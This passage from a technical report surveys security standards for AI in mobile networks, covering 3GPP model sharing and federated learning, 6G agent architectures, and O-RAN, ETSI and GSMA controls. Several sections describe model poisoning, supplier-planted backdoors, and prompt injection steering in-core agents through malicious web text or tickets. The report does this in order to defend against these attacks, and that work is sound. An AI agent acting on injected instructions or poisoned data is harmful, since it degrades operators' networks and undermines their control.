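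Annex X also requires functions to obtain a token before they request analytics or supply the data behind them. Data sent through the messaging framework must be protected against eavesdropping, tampering and replay (resending an old message). Core functions must support TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, with both sides proving their identity. They must use it unless the operator protects the network in another way.

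None of this makes the data true, so the NWDAF can still receive an exact copy of a phone's false report.

### Fetching and storing a model

A token that says only "may use the model service" is too broad when one NWDAF trains models for many purposes. 3GPP noted this problem in its 2023 study and recommended tokens that include an Analytics ID, a label for one kind of analytics, such as load forecasts or abnormal behaviour. The NWDAF that runs a model would obtain it in these steps:

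1. The training NWDAF registers with the NRF. For each Analytics ID, it lists the suppliers whose products may receive its models.
2. The NWDAF that will run the model registers too, stating its own supplier.
3. When it needs a model, it asks the NRF for a token and names the Analytics ID.
4. The NRF compares its supplier with the list and, if they match, issues a token that contains the Analytics ID.
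5. The training NWDAF checks the token and decides whether to release the particular model it has selected.

Suppose supplier A's training NWDAF lists suppliers A and B for load forecasts, but only A for abnormal behaviour. An NWDAF from B can get a token for the load model, but the NRF rejects its request for a token for the abnormal-behaviour model.

The training NWDAF can keep its models in a shared store, the analytical data repository function (ADRF). The study does not treat this store as fully trusted, because anyone who broke into it could copy every model. It therefore recommends encrypting models in the store, unless the store and the training NWDAF belong to the same system, the same supplier and the same operator's security domain. Before it releases a model, the store must check that the training NWDAF has approved the recipient.

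In one proposed method, the training NWDAF sends the recipient a decryption key that only the recipient can use and a single-use credential for the store. Several other proposals left the encryption method outside 3GPP's scope. The conclusions require encryption but let the operator and its suppliers decide who trusts whom when they build the system. Two suppliers may therefore need a private agreement about keys before their products can exchange an encrypted model.

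Encrypted storage is a good defence against theft of the model file from the store. It doesn't prevent extraction through the model's answers, or remove a backdoor that the supplier planted before encrypting the model.

### Joining a federated-learning group

The study considers threats from both the server and the members of a federated-learning group. An unauthorised server could use up a member's computing capacity, train on its sensitive data or infer details of that data from the updates. An unauthorised member could obtain the shared model or degrade it. Degrading the model is in effect poisoning, but the study attributes it only to unauthorised members.

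The recommended procedure resembles the one for fetching a model. Each NWDAF registers as a server or a client for a given Analytics ID, and a client lists the suppliers whose servers may use it. The server requests a token that names the Analytics ID, and the NRF issues it if the server's supplier is on the client's list. The client checks the token and can apply stricter rules of its own before it starts training.

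The client needs no token to join. 3GPP treats its authorisation as implicit because a client can take part only if the server selects it. This prevents an NWDAF from joining without being selected, but it gives the server no new reason to trust the clients it selects.

Permission by supplier is also fairly coarse. For example, an operator might have three servers from supplier B in its live network and a fourth in a test laboratory. If the live clients accept supplier B, an intruder who takes over the laboratory server can get tokens to use those clients. Under another proposal in the study, each client would register a list of individual servers it accepts. The laboratory server would then be refused, but an operator with 30 clients would have to update 30 lists to add a fifth server. 3GPP recommended the simpler check by supplier and let clients add finer checks locally. An operator with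 separate test and live networks should probably use these finer checks.

Another proposal put the identity of the training group and the model into the token. The recommended token only needs to include the Analytics ID, so it would not by itself distinguish two training runs for the same kind of forecast. If the operator stops one run because it suspects poisoning, the server could still hold a valid token for the same clients until the token expires.

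In later discussions, participants have not always agreed on which exchanges need protection. One case concerned the transfer of analytics context, the information that one analytics function sends to another when it passes on a task. 3GPP (2025) recorded a proposal to reply to another working group that 3GPP's security experts had no consensus on whether such transfers raised a security issue.

### Training with an outside application

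In the federated learning described so far, every NWDAF has the same kinds of measurements about different areas. Release 19 adds vertical federated learning, in which an operator and an outside application have different kinds of data about the same people. 3GPP studied its security in TR 33.784.

For example, a video company knows when playback stalled, while the operator knows the signal strength and cell load. They first match their shared customers. The operator's part of the model then turns its measurements into a number, and the company's part does the same with its own data. The sum predicts whether playback will stall. The video company calculates the error and tells the operator how to adjust its part.

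Even though neither side hands over its records, matching customers can reveal who uses the video service, and the numbers exchanged in training may reveal a subscriber's location or habits. Authorising the company to take part does not prevent these leaks, so the parties also need a private way to match customers and limits on what they exchange.

The arrangement is harder to protect against poisoning than a group of NWDAFs. Suppose the model adds a number from the operator's part to one from the company's, and predicts a stall when the sum is above 2.5. The operator's part gives 2 and the company's gives 1, so the model correctly predicts a stall. If the company sends −2 instead, the sum is 0 and the model no longer predicts one. The operator can't use the median to remove the false value, because the two numbers measure different things and there is no honest majority. The operator can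 limit the range of values it accepts, or compare the joint model with one trained only on its own data.

Under Annex X, data from applications outside the operator's network already passes through a gateway, the network exposure function. The gateway gives the operator one place to identify the application and block its access. TR 33.784 is a study, so its other solutions bind suppliers only where 3GPP copies them into a specification.

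3GPP has also designed a service at the application layer, above the core network, that helps applications manage models and find partners for training. Release 20 includes a study of this service's security and a second study of AI in the core, neither of which is binding.

### AI security in the 6G study

3GPP began its work on AI in 6G by studying use cases. *Agent in 6G* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026) reports that 3GPP completed this study in early 2026 and then listed six functional requirements in a working draft. The architecture study began in 2025, and the security study, TR 33.801-01, depends heavily on its results.

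In February 2026, companies at the meeting in Goa merged six proposals for an AI section in the security study into one, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026). Its 14 backers included Nokia, Ericsson, Huawei and China Mobile. The section would have covered the security and privacy of whatever AI mechanisms the 6G architecture and application studies define. The proposal named no threats or requirements, and its spaces for key issues and interim agreements were empty.

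The meeting "noted" the proposal, which means that it did not adopt it. The decision list includes no reason. The missing architecture may have been a factor, since Orange called a different proposal at the same meeting premature for that reason. The broad support makes it unlikely that most companies think AI needs no security work. In April, Ericsson's *Designing 6G security* still said that 3GPP's security group would define standards for the security of AI systems.

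The draft that followed the meeting, version 0.3.0 of 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026), has seven security areas, none of them on AI. The merged proposal had listed AI security as the seventh, but the draft's seventh area is data collection for security monitoring. This could help an operator notice a misbehaving NWDAF, though the draft doesn't mention that use.

The draft has four key issues: trust between parts of the network, the hierarchy of encryption keys, control messages at a low layer of the radio link, and the separation of keys when a phone moves between base stations. It contains no interim agreement on any of them. All four could affect a network that uses AI, but none concerns an AI model or agent.

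Two disputes at the February meeting affect AI more directly. One concerned an appendix that describes who might attack a 6G network. Ten participants, including Nokia and Huawei, wanted to remove it, and nine, including Ericsson and Vodafone, wanted to keep it. They agreed to decide once Ericsson supplied an example. For AI, the appendix could determine whether designers have to plan for an authorised NWDAF that sends false updates. If they assume every authorised function is honest, they have no reason to look for a defence.

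The other dispute was about user consent when phones collect data to train models in the network. A radio working group had asked about this, but 3GPP recorded that the companies had no consensus, and Orange objected even to a reply that said so. The radio group therefore received no answer to that question.

### Rival designs for AI in the 6G core

3GPP's architecture group began by assuming that operators can decide whether to use AI and which kinds, according to a 3GPP draft containing at least six possible designs. By July 2026, a GSMA presentation (2026) described three competing positions on where AI should sit in the core network.

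ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* describes two designs, both of which 3GPP approved for further study in May. In variant 18.1, new agent-based network functions inside the core receive a goal from a user or an application and call the existing network functions as tools. Supporters include China Mobile, Huawei and ZTE. In variant 18.3, AI stays in a separate domain and reaches the core only through a translator function, so the existing core functions stay free of AI and behave predictably. Nokia, Ericsson, AT&T, T-Mobile and Google support this design. SK Telecom supports both.

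#### Agents inside the core

If a customer asks for a smoother connection during a video call, an agent in variant 18.1 might request a forecast from the NWDAF, have the policy function prioritize the call and move the traffic to a less busy part of the core. Each of these functions has to check more than the agent's identity, since the same agent could be acting for someone with no right to priority. A token modelled on the two-name token in Annex X could name both the agent and the customer, and permit a change only to that customer's call.

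Such a token limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. If malicious text on a web page reaches the agent through the customer's assistant, the agent could still make an unwanted change to the customer's own service. Variant 18.1 would also need permissions for each tool, limits on how often an agent can use each one, and a record of the original request. Some goals also affect other people. If 500 customers in one cell all ask for priority, each request may be authorised, but granting all of them would leave little capacity for everyone else.

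#### A translator at the boundary

In variant 18.3, the translator can accept a short list of requests, such as "raise the priority of this call for one hour", and reject everything else. An agent that has read a malicious ticket can't delete a network slice if the list has no request for deleting one. Because the core functions remain predictable, engineers can also test how they respond to each permitted request.

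The translator then becomes an attractive target, since an intruder who controls it could send commands that the core functions accept. It needs narrow permissions, and the core functions should check its commands too. The list of requests could also grow as operators want more from their agents. Engineers can test all 90 ordered pairs of different types when there are 10 types of request, but 200 types would make 39,800 pairs. Variant 18.3 is probably easier to secure at first, but it could lose much of that advantage if the translator eventually passes nearly everything.

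Both designs have to let the operator stop the AI. According to ABI Research, 3GPP members agreed that every AI-driven action must pass through a control layer governed by the operator, who can override or completely disable the AI. The override should work even if the agent does not respond to commands, and the network has to keep working once the agent is off. Keeping it working is simpler in variant 18.3, where the core functions already work without AI. In variant 18.1, the operator needs a tested replacement for the coordination the agent was doing.

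ABI Research expects 3GPP to specify both designs and leave the choice to operators and suppliers. The security group would then have two sets of interfaces to protect. The group may also have to deal with agents on phones, because 3GPP is considering a design in which the 6G core registers these agents and helps them find each other. A SIM can prove which subscription a phone uses, but not which software is running as its agent or what the subscriber has allowed the agent to do.

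### What 3GPP should standardise

Many of 3GPP's members think it should protect the connections between components and leave the models to their developers. A proposal for an AI section at an earlier 3GPP meeting included authentication for components that use AI but placed the design and security of the algorithms outside 3GPP's scope. TR 33.738 similarly leaves the choice of attack detection algorithm to the operator.

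The evidence on defences considerably supports this view. If 3GPP had required distillation after it tested well on an interference detector in 2024, suppliers would still have had to use it when adversarial training did better a year later. No single aggregation rule suits every federated-learning group either, since the median also discards accurate updates from unusual regions.

Standards are also only one part of security, and Ericsson lists development, deployment and operation as the others. A supplier can build a limit on the size of updates into its federated-learning server without a 3GPP standard, because the server can apply the limit by itself.

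Critics of this division can point to 3GPP's own analysis. TR 33.738 notes that an authenticated function may become untrustworthy, but the checks it recommends for federated learning end once the server has a valid token and has chosen its clients. A hijacked NWDAF passes all of these checks, and so does one trained on falsified phone reports. If 3GPP leaves this problem to suppliers, one product may protect an operator well and another not at all, even if both conform to the standard.

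Products from different suppliers need to exchange some information, and the narrow view, though right about algorithms, doesn't explain why 3GPP should leave that information out. A server from supplier A can't easily find out which cells and dates contributed to an update from supplier B unless both use the same format. It also can't warn other servers about a suspicious client without a common message. 3GPP could specify the format and the message without choosing a way to detect poisoning, much as its new work on security events defines what functions report and leaves the analysis to the operator. An operator that discovered falsified reports in one city could then tell every server, whichever company had built it, to exclude the updates trained on them.

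## What O-RAN, ETSI and the GSMA ask for

3GPP leaves the xApps and rApps on O-RAN's controllers to the O-RAN ALLIANCE, while ETSI and the GSMA give operators broader advice. Work on a security standard usually goes through four steps. Engineers first analyse threats, such as an intruder replacing a model file on a controller. They then turn the threat into a requirement, such as "the controller shall check a model's signature before loading it". Next, they write a test, in which a laboratory changes one byte of a signed model and checks that the controller refuses to load it. Finally, the version of the product that passed the test receives a certificate.

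O-RAN has published a threat analysis and a long list of requirements for AI, but its announcements show little progress on tests or certificates. An operator can use a threat analysis to decide where to spend money, and it can write requirements into a supplier's contract. With a test, the operator can settle a dispute over whether the supplier met a requirement. If the product is certified, the operator may not need to run the test itself.

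### O-RAN's catalogue of AI threats

O-RAN's Security Work Group (WG11) writes its security specifications. According to an update from the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025), in 2024 the group analysed threats to AI using a 2023 list of ten machine-learning risks from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, and a 2021 report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Together, these sources cover threats including altered inputs, poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, model theft and attacks through suppliers. The group added 39 AI threats to its general catalogue, bringing the total to more than 160.

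The group analysed the 39 with STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For instance, a rogue xApp that changes the stored load of cell C is tampering, and someone who reconstructs a subscriber's journey from a model causes information disclosure. The group also estimated each threat's impact and then wrote requirements to counter the threats.

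O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) catalogues threats and rates each by severity and likelihood. O-RAN reclassified it from a specification to a technical report because it contains no requirements.

O-RAN ALLIANCE's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* lists new evasion threats in the catalogue. It also lists model dependency and watermark stripping (where a thief removes the hidden mark that identifies a model's owner) as additions to the group's separate study of AI security. Neither these additions nor the attacks that O-RAN names from the two original lists include prompt injection, although researchers have already designed rApps that use language models.

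In July 2026, O-RAN changed its catalogue to take existing requirements into account when estimating the remaining risk, according to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026). This is sensible, but a requirement lowers the risk in a real network only if suppliers meet it. If O-RAN rates poisoning as less likely because its specification requires "data poisoning prevention", and a supplier's filter misses half of the false records, the operator's risk is higher than the published rating.

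### The mandatory AI controls

In February 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE published a summary of its mandatory security requirements. The AI part had 14 entries, up from eight a year earlier. Some cover the integrity and confidentiality of models, and authentication and authorisation for anyone who uses them. Others require the developer to obtain data securely, clean it and protect it from poisoning. The last entry reads only "Robust AI/ML models". Most of the rest are techniques for building models, including adversarial training, differential privacy, distillation, ensembles, regular retraining and explainable models.

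The entry "feature selection" normally means choosing which measurements a model uses, so a developer could leave out one that phones can easily falsify. "Energy and latency obfuscation" means hiding how much power and time a model uses. If a model takes 2 milliseconds for ordinary inputs and 5 for inputs it checks twice, an attacker who can time it learns which inputs look suspicious. Making every decision take 5 milliseconds would hide the difference but use half the time available in the fastest control loop on a near-real-time RIC.

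The summary doesn't define "model splitting". It could mean dividing one neural network between two machines to protect against theft, since an intruder on either would get only part of it. It could also mean protecting against poisoning by training several models on separate parts of the data, as in the voting defence that Losada and colleagues tested.

#### Who has to do what

The summary lists all 14 entries as mandatory and refers to the full specification for details. It doesn't divide the work between suppliers and operators or give any exceptions. As with any O-RAN specification, the requirements bind a supplier that claims conformity or accepts the specification in a contract.

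Applying the whole list to every model would be unreasonable, because differential privacy does little for a model trained on cell totals and an ensemble can be too slow for the fastest control loop. A usable requirement needs a condition, for example "if the training data contains individual journeys, the supplier shall state the value of ε".

It also needs to name who is responsible. Only the party that trains a model can apply differential privacy during training, while the controller's supplier has to enforce permissions when the model runs. An operator that retrains an rApp on its own measurements has to clean that data itself.

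An operator should also avoid copying the summary into a contract, because one version probably contains a typing error. The 2025 version lists "A1 authentication and authorization" under AI, and the 2026 version lists "AI authentication and authorization" in the same place. The first refers to the interface between the two controllers, and the second to access to AI in general.

#### Which version applies

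The binding requirements have changed quickly. Version 13 added requirements for AI, and in the same batch of documents the O-RAN ALLIANCE added to its AI study a table of controls that it recommended making binding. Version 14, in February 2026, added continuous security monitoring of AI and checks on a model's dependencies. O-RAN's summary of version 15 mentions no new AI requirements, only stronger rules against unauthorised software and for handling failed updates, which also protect xApps.

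ETSI republishes O-RAN's security documents under its own numbers, and these copies can be old. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.01, which has no clause on AI. An operator that cites this edition in a tender would get none of the AI controls. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025) and ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) are just as far behind:

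| Document | Version in ETSI's copy, June 2025 | O-RAN's version, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 9.01 | 15 |
| Tests | 7 | 13 |
| Threats and risks | 3 | 9 |

O-RAN publishes three batches of documents a year, according to O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026), so six versions span about two years. A contract should therefore name O-RAN's own version number and the clauses that apply.

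### Requirements without tests

The threat of model dependency shows how far work on AI security has got through the four steps. In February 2026, O-RAN added the threat to its AI study and added corresponding checks to its requirements. Its summaries of the test specification from February and July don't mention a test for these checks or any other AI requirement. They mostly describe tests of certificates, passwords, malformed messages and encryption on the link to the radio unit.

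This follows what operators asked for. When O-RAN polled its operator members in early 2025, their six security priorities included stronger encryption, certificate management and product certification, but not AI. These priorities are reasonable for operators that are just starting to deploy O-RAN, because an intruder who can read and change traffic between components can do a lot of harm without attacking a model.

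Some existing tests protect models indirectly. ETSI's copy of the test specification includes tests of how the near-real-time RIC handles invalid input and whether it recovers from a flood of messages. But a RIC can pass the invalid-input tests and still act on a false report, because a reported load of 5% is valid input even if it is false.

#### Can a laboratory test a "robust" model?

A laboratory can't test robustness unless the requirement states the attack and the lowest acceptable result. Suppose an interference detector must stay at least 90% accurate when an attacker changes each input value by up to 0.1. With changes of that size, the detector that Gajjar and colleagues attacked was 98.8% accurate against the weakest attack and 22% against the strongest, so it would pass or fail depending on which attack the laboratory chose.

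The number of inputs also matters. If a detector's true accuracy under attack is 90%, a test with 100 altered inputs will usually give a result between 84% and 96%, so the detector could pass or fail by chance. With 1,000 inputs, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

The other entries in O-RAN's list vary in how easily a laboratory could test them. The tests in this table are only illustrations:

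| Entry | Possible test | What the tester needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Model integrity | Change one byte of a signed model and try to load it | Which component checks the signature |
| Model authorisation | Request the model with another application's token | Which applications may use the model |
| Data cleaning | Add 1,000 false records and count how many remain | What the false records look like and how many may remain |
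| Differential privacy | Recalculate ε from the noise and the training settings | The largest ε allowed, and whether it protects one report or one subscriber |
| Explainable models | Ask engineers to find the causes of known wrong decisions | Who needs the explanation and how often they must be right |
| Robust models | Attack the model and measure its accuracy | The attacker's access, the size of the changes and the lowest accuracy allowed |

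Naming one fixed attack in the requirement would make the test repeatable, but suppliers could train their models to resist that attack and little else. It would probably be better to fix the attacker's access, the largest permitted change and the time available, and let the laboratory choose its method. Two laboratories might reach different results, which is a drawback for a certificate, but the test would better measure how a model withstands an attacker who knows the defence.

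### Signing, software inventories and zero trust for xApps

O-RAN's general rules for applications are clearer than its rules for AI, and they probably do more to protect xApps now. Under these rules, the supplier signs each application and the RAN's management framework checks the signature. To sign an xApp, the supplier computes a digital fingerprint of the package and encodes it with a secret key. The framework computes the fingerprint again and uses the supplier's public key to check it against the signed one. If someone has changed the package in transit, the fingerprints don't match.

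Signing the xApp package stops an outsider from slipping a backdoored model into a genuine xApp, provided the model is inside the package. If the xApp downloads a new model every week, the package's signature doesn't cover it, so the supplier has to sign each new model too. A signature also doesn't help if the supplier planted the backdoor, as in the experiment by Lacava and colleagues.

The supplier must also include a signed software bill of materials, or component list, with every delivery. An operator with 50 applications of 200 components each can then search 10,000 entries for a flawed library in seconds, instead of asking 50 suppliers. But an ordinary bill of materials won't reveal poisoned training data, and it may not show that a supplier built its model on another party's pre-trained model. O-RAN's new dependency checks could help with the second problem.

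#### What zero trust adds

Zero trust limits what an xApp can do after the operator has admitted it. O-RAN requires both sides of a programming interface to identify themselves with certificates, and it requires OAuth 2.0 tokens that give each application only the permissions it needs. In 2025, it added expiry times for these permissions. For example, a steering xApp could hold a token that lets it read throughput figures for an hour but not change them.

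For the E2 interface, where the near-real-time RIC sends commands to base stations, O-RAN's summary lists IPsec, which encrypts the connection and identifies both ends, but no authorisation method. IPsec identifies the RIC but not the xApp behind a command, so commands from different xApps all reach the base station as messages from the trusted RIC. The RIC therefore has to check whether each xApp may issue a command before sending it on.

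O-RAN measures its progress with a four-stage model from the US cybersecurity agency CISA: Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal. In July 2026, O-RAN reported that its specifications had reached the Initial stage. This rating covers only the specifications, so an operator that leaves the controls switched off does not benefit.

O-RAN also decided that its specifications won't cover contextual information beyond identity. Suppose a steering xApp that normally reads data on 200 phones suddenly starts reading data on 20,000, while its certificate and token are still valid. An operator that wants to suspend the xApp automatically has to design that rule itself, although the monitoring in O-RAN's new requirements may raise the alarm.

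### ETSI's report on AI in telecoms

ETSI's June 2025 report *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (TR 104 051) covers more of the network than O-RAN's study because it includes the NWDAF, fault management, trouble tickets, customer retention and models on phones. For these uses, it describes what the model does and which attacks could affect it, using attack classes from the US standards institute NIST, such as evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks.

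The shared classes help engineers apply research from one part of the network to another, for example from fault detection to customer retention.

The advice on defences is much less detailed. ETSI recommends robust training and ensembles, for example, but doesn't say how large an attack the model should withstand or how many models an ensemble should contain. It gives far more detail on delivering models to phones, which is closer to the ordinary work of a telecom standards body. An operator can use the report to make sure it hasn't overlooked a model or a class of attack, but not to decide whether a supplier's defence is good enough.

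### ETSI's baseline standard for AI security

ETSI also has a general standard for AI security, EN 304 223 (*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2026), which follows a specification it completed in April 2025 (*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025). The standard excludes systems that academics build purely for research. According to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*, it covers systems that contain deep neural networks, including generative AI, and are intended for real use. One steering xApp picks out slow phones with a support vector machine, which is not a deep neural network, so that model might fall outside the standard if an operator used it alone.

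arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary of the standard, describes several provisions that would affect an operator with an energy-saving rApp. The first assigns responsibilities to developers, system operators and data custodians. The rApp's supplier would be the developer and the mobile operator the system operator. If the mobile operator retrains the model on its own data, it probably takes on some of the developer's responsibilities too, and the contract should say which.

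Another provision calls for logs of what the system and its users do. With 70 cells and one decision per cell every 15 minutes, the operator would log 6,720 decisions a day, which is very little data. To be useful after an attack, each entry should include the model's version and the load figures the model received. The operator should also log every change to the model's threshold and who made it.

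The standard also covers recovery from attacks specific to AI. If the operator keeps backups for 30 days and discovers that someone poisoned the model 60 days ago, it has no clean version to restore. It would need to keep some older models and their training data.

These provisions are general enough to apply to a bank's chatbot as well as a mobile network. They are useful for the NWDAF and for language-model agents, which O-RAN's specifications don't cover. But they don't address the timing of control loops or conflicts between xApps, so the standard can't replace O-RAN's requirements.

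### The GSMA's baseline controls

The GSMA's *Baseline Security Controls* (2025), or FS.31, is a voluntary checklist that operators use to assess themselves. They don't have to show the GSMA their results. Version 7, from December 2025, has 17 controls for O-RAN, which the GSMA based on O-RAN's specifications. One of these controls, ORAN-007, is about AI.

Under ORAN-007's seven measures, operators should protect models from tampering and unauthorised access, monitor how applications use them, secure the whole process from training to operation, and check its certification and security. They should also restrict who can use AI services, sign models and their libraries, and promptly replace any model with a known security problem. The control doesn't mention adversarial training, differential privacy or most of the other techniques in O-RAN's list. Leaving them out makes the control easier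 to follow and fits Ericsson's advice to start with ordinary security measures.

Other parts of FS.31 help protect models without mentioning AI. One radio control asks operators to watch for unusual handover patterns and service disruption that could come from jammers or false base stations. This monitoring could reveal an attack that misleads a steering model over the air. Further O-RAN controls cover rolling back a failed or compromised update, and deleting data and keys when an operator retires an application.

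Operators rate each control from 0 to 5. At Level 1, an operator has compared the control with its current practice and drawn up a plan. At Level 3, it has fully adopted the control in its policies and practices. Level 4 includes plans to monitor whether the control works, and Level 5 requires several rounds of review, for example over six months or more. An operator could therefore honestly report Level 3 for AI monitoring without knowing whether the monitoring would catch a poisoned model. The GSMA reasonably advises against aiming for Level 5 everywhere, but the controls on a model that can cut off emergency service should reach at least Level 4.

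FS.31 has no separate section on AI outside O-RAN. An operator could still use ORAN-007 to assess its NWDAF or its language-model agents, since little in the seven measures is specific to a RIC. For the agents, it would have to add controls on what they may do, because signing a model doesn't protect it from prompt injection.

### Equipment assurance and what it leaves out

The GSMA also runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which is voluntary for suppliers. Auditors examine how a supplier develops and maintains its products, and laboratories test the products. The tests come from security assurance specifications (SCAS), each of which covers one type of equipment. 3GPP writes them for its own network functions, and O-RAN has begun to write them for O-RAN components.

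In February 2026, O-RAN planned specifications for three components that year: the radio unit, the distributed unit and the RAN's management framework. It published the radio unit's specification in July, together with the rules for a security certificate. Laboratories can also use this specification under NESAS and other certification schemes, if those schemes adopt it. O-RAN included the distributed unit's specification in the next batch, which O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Statements and Announcements* dates to 11 October.

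A certificate for a radio unit gives a model some protection, since a hijacked unit could falsify the model's input data. But the unit doesn't host xApps, so its certificate gives no evidence of how well they resist attack. The management framework is more relevant because it includes the non-real-time RIC and checks new applications. The near-real-time RIC, where xApps run, was not in the plan for 2026. O-RAN's programme so far has rules only for the radio unit, so an operator that follows ORAN-007 and looks for a security certificate for AI services won't find one there.

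Even a future certificate for the controller would probably not cover each model. If an operator retrains 20 models every month, testing all 240 versions a year for two weeks each would take 480 weeks of laboratory time. A certificate could more realistically show that the controller refuses unsigned models, enforces permissions and can return to an earlier version. The operator would then test each retrained model itself.

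### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act could make some of these controls a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which can include public mobile networks. A safety component either has a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. Most traffic-steering models would therefore fall outside the high-risk category, because their errors usually only slow down service. A model that can switch off the last cell providing emergency calls is harder to classify. The operator would have a stronger argument that the model is not high-risk if a hard limit outside the model prevented it from doing so. Systems used only for cybersecurity, such as intrusion detectors, don't count as safety components.

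As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this category's duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators should check the current timetable.
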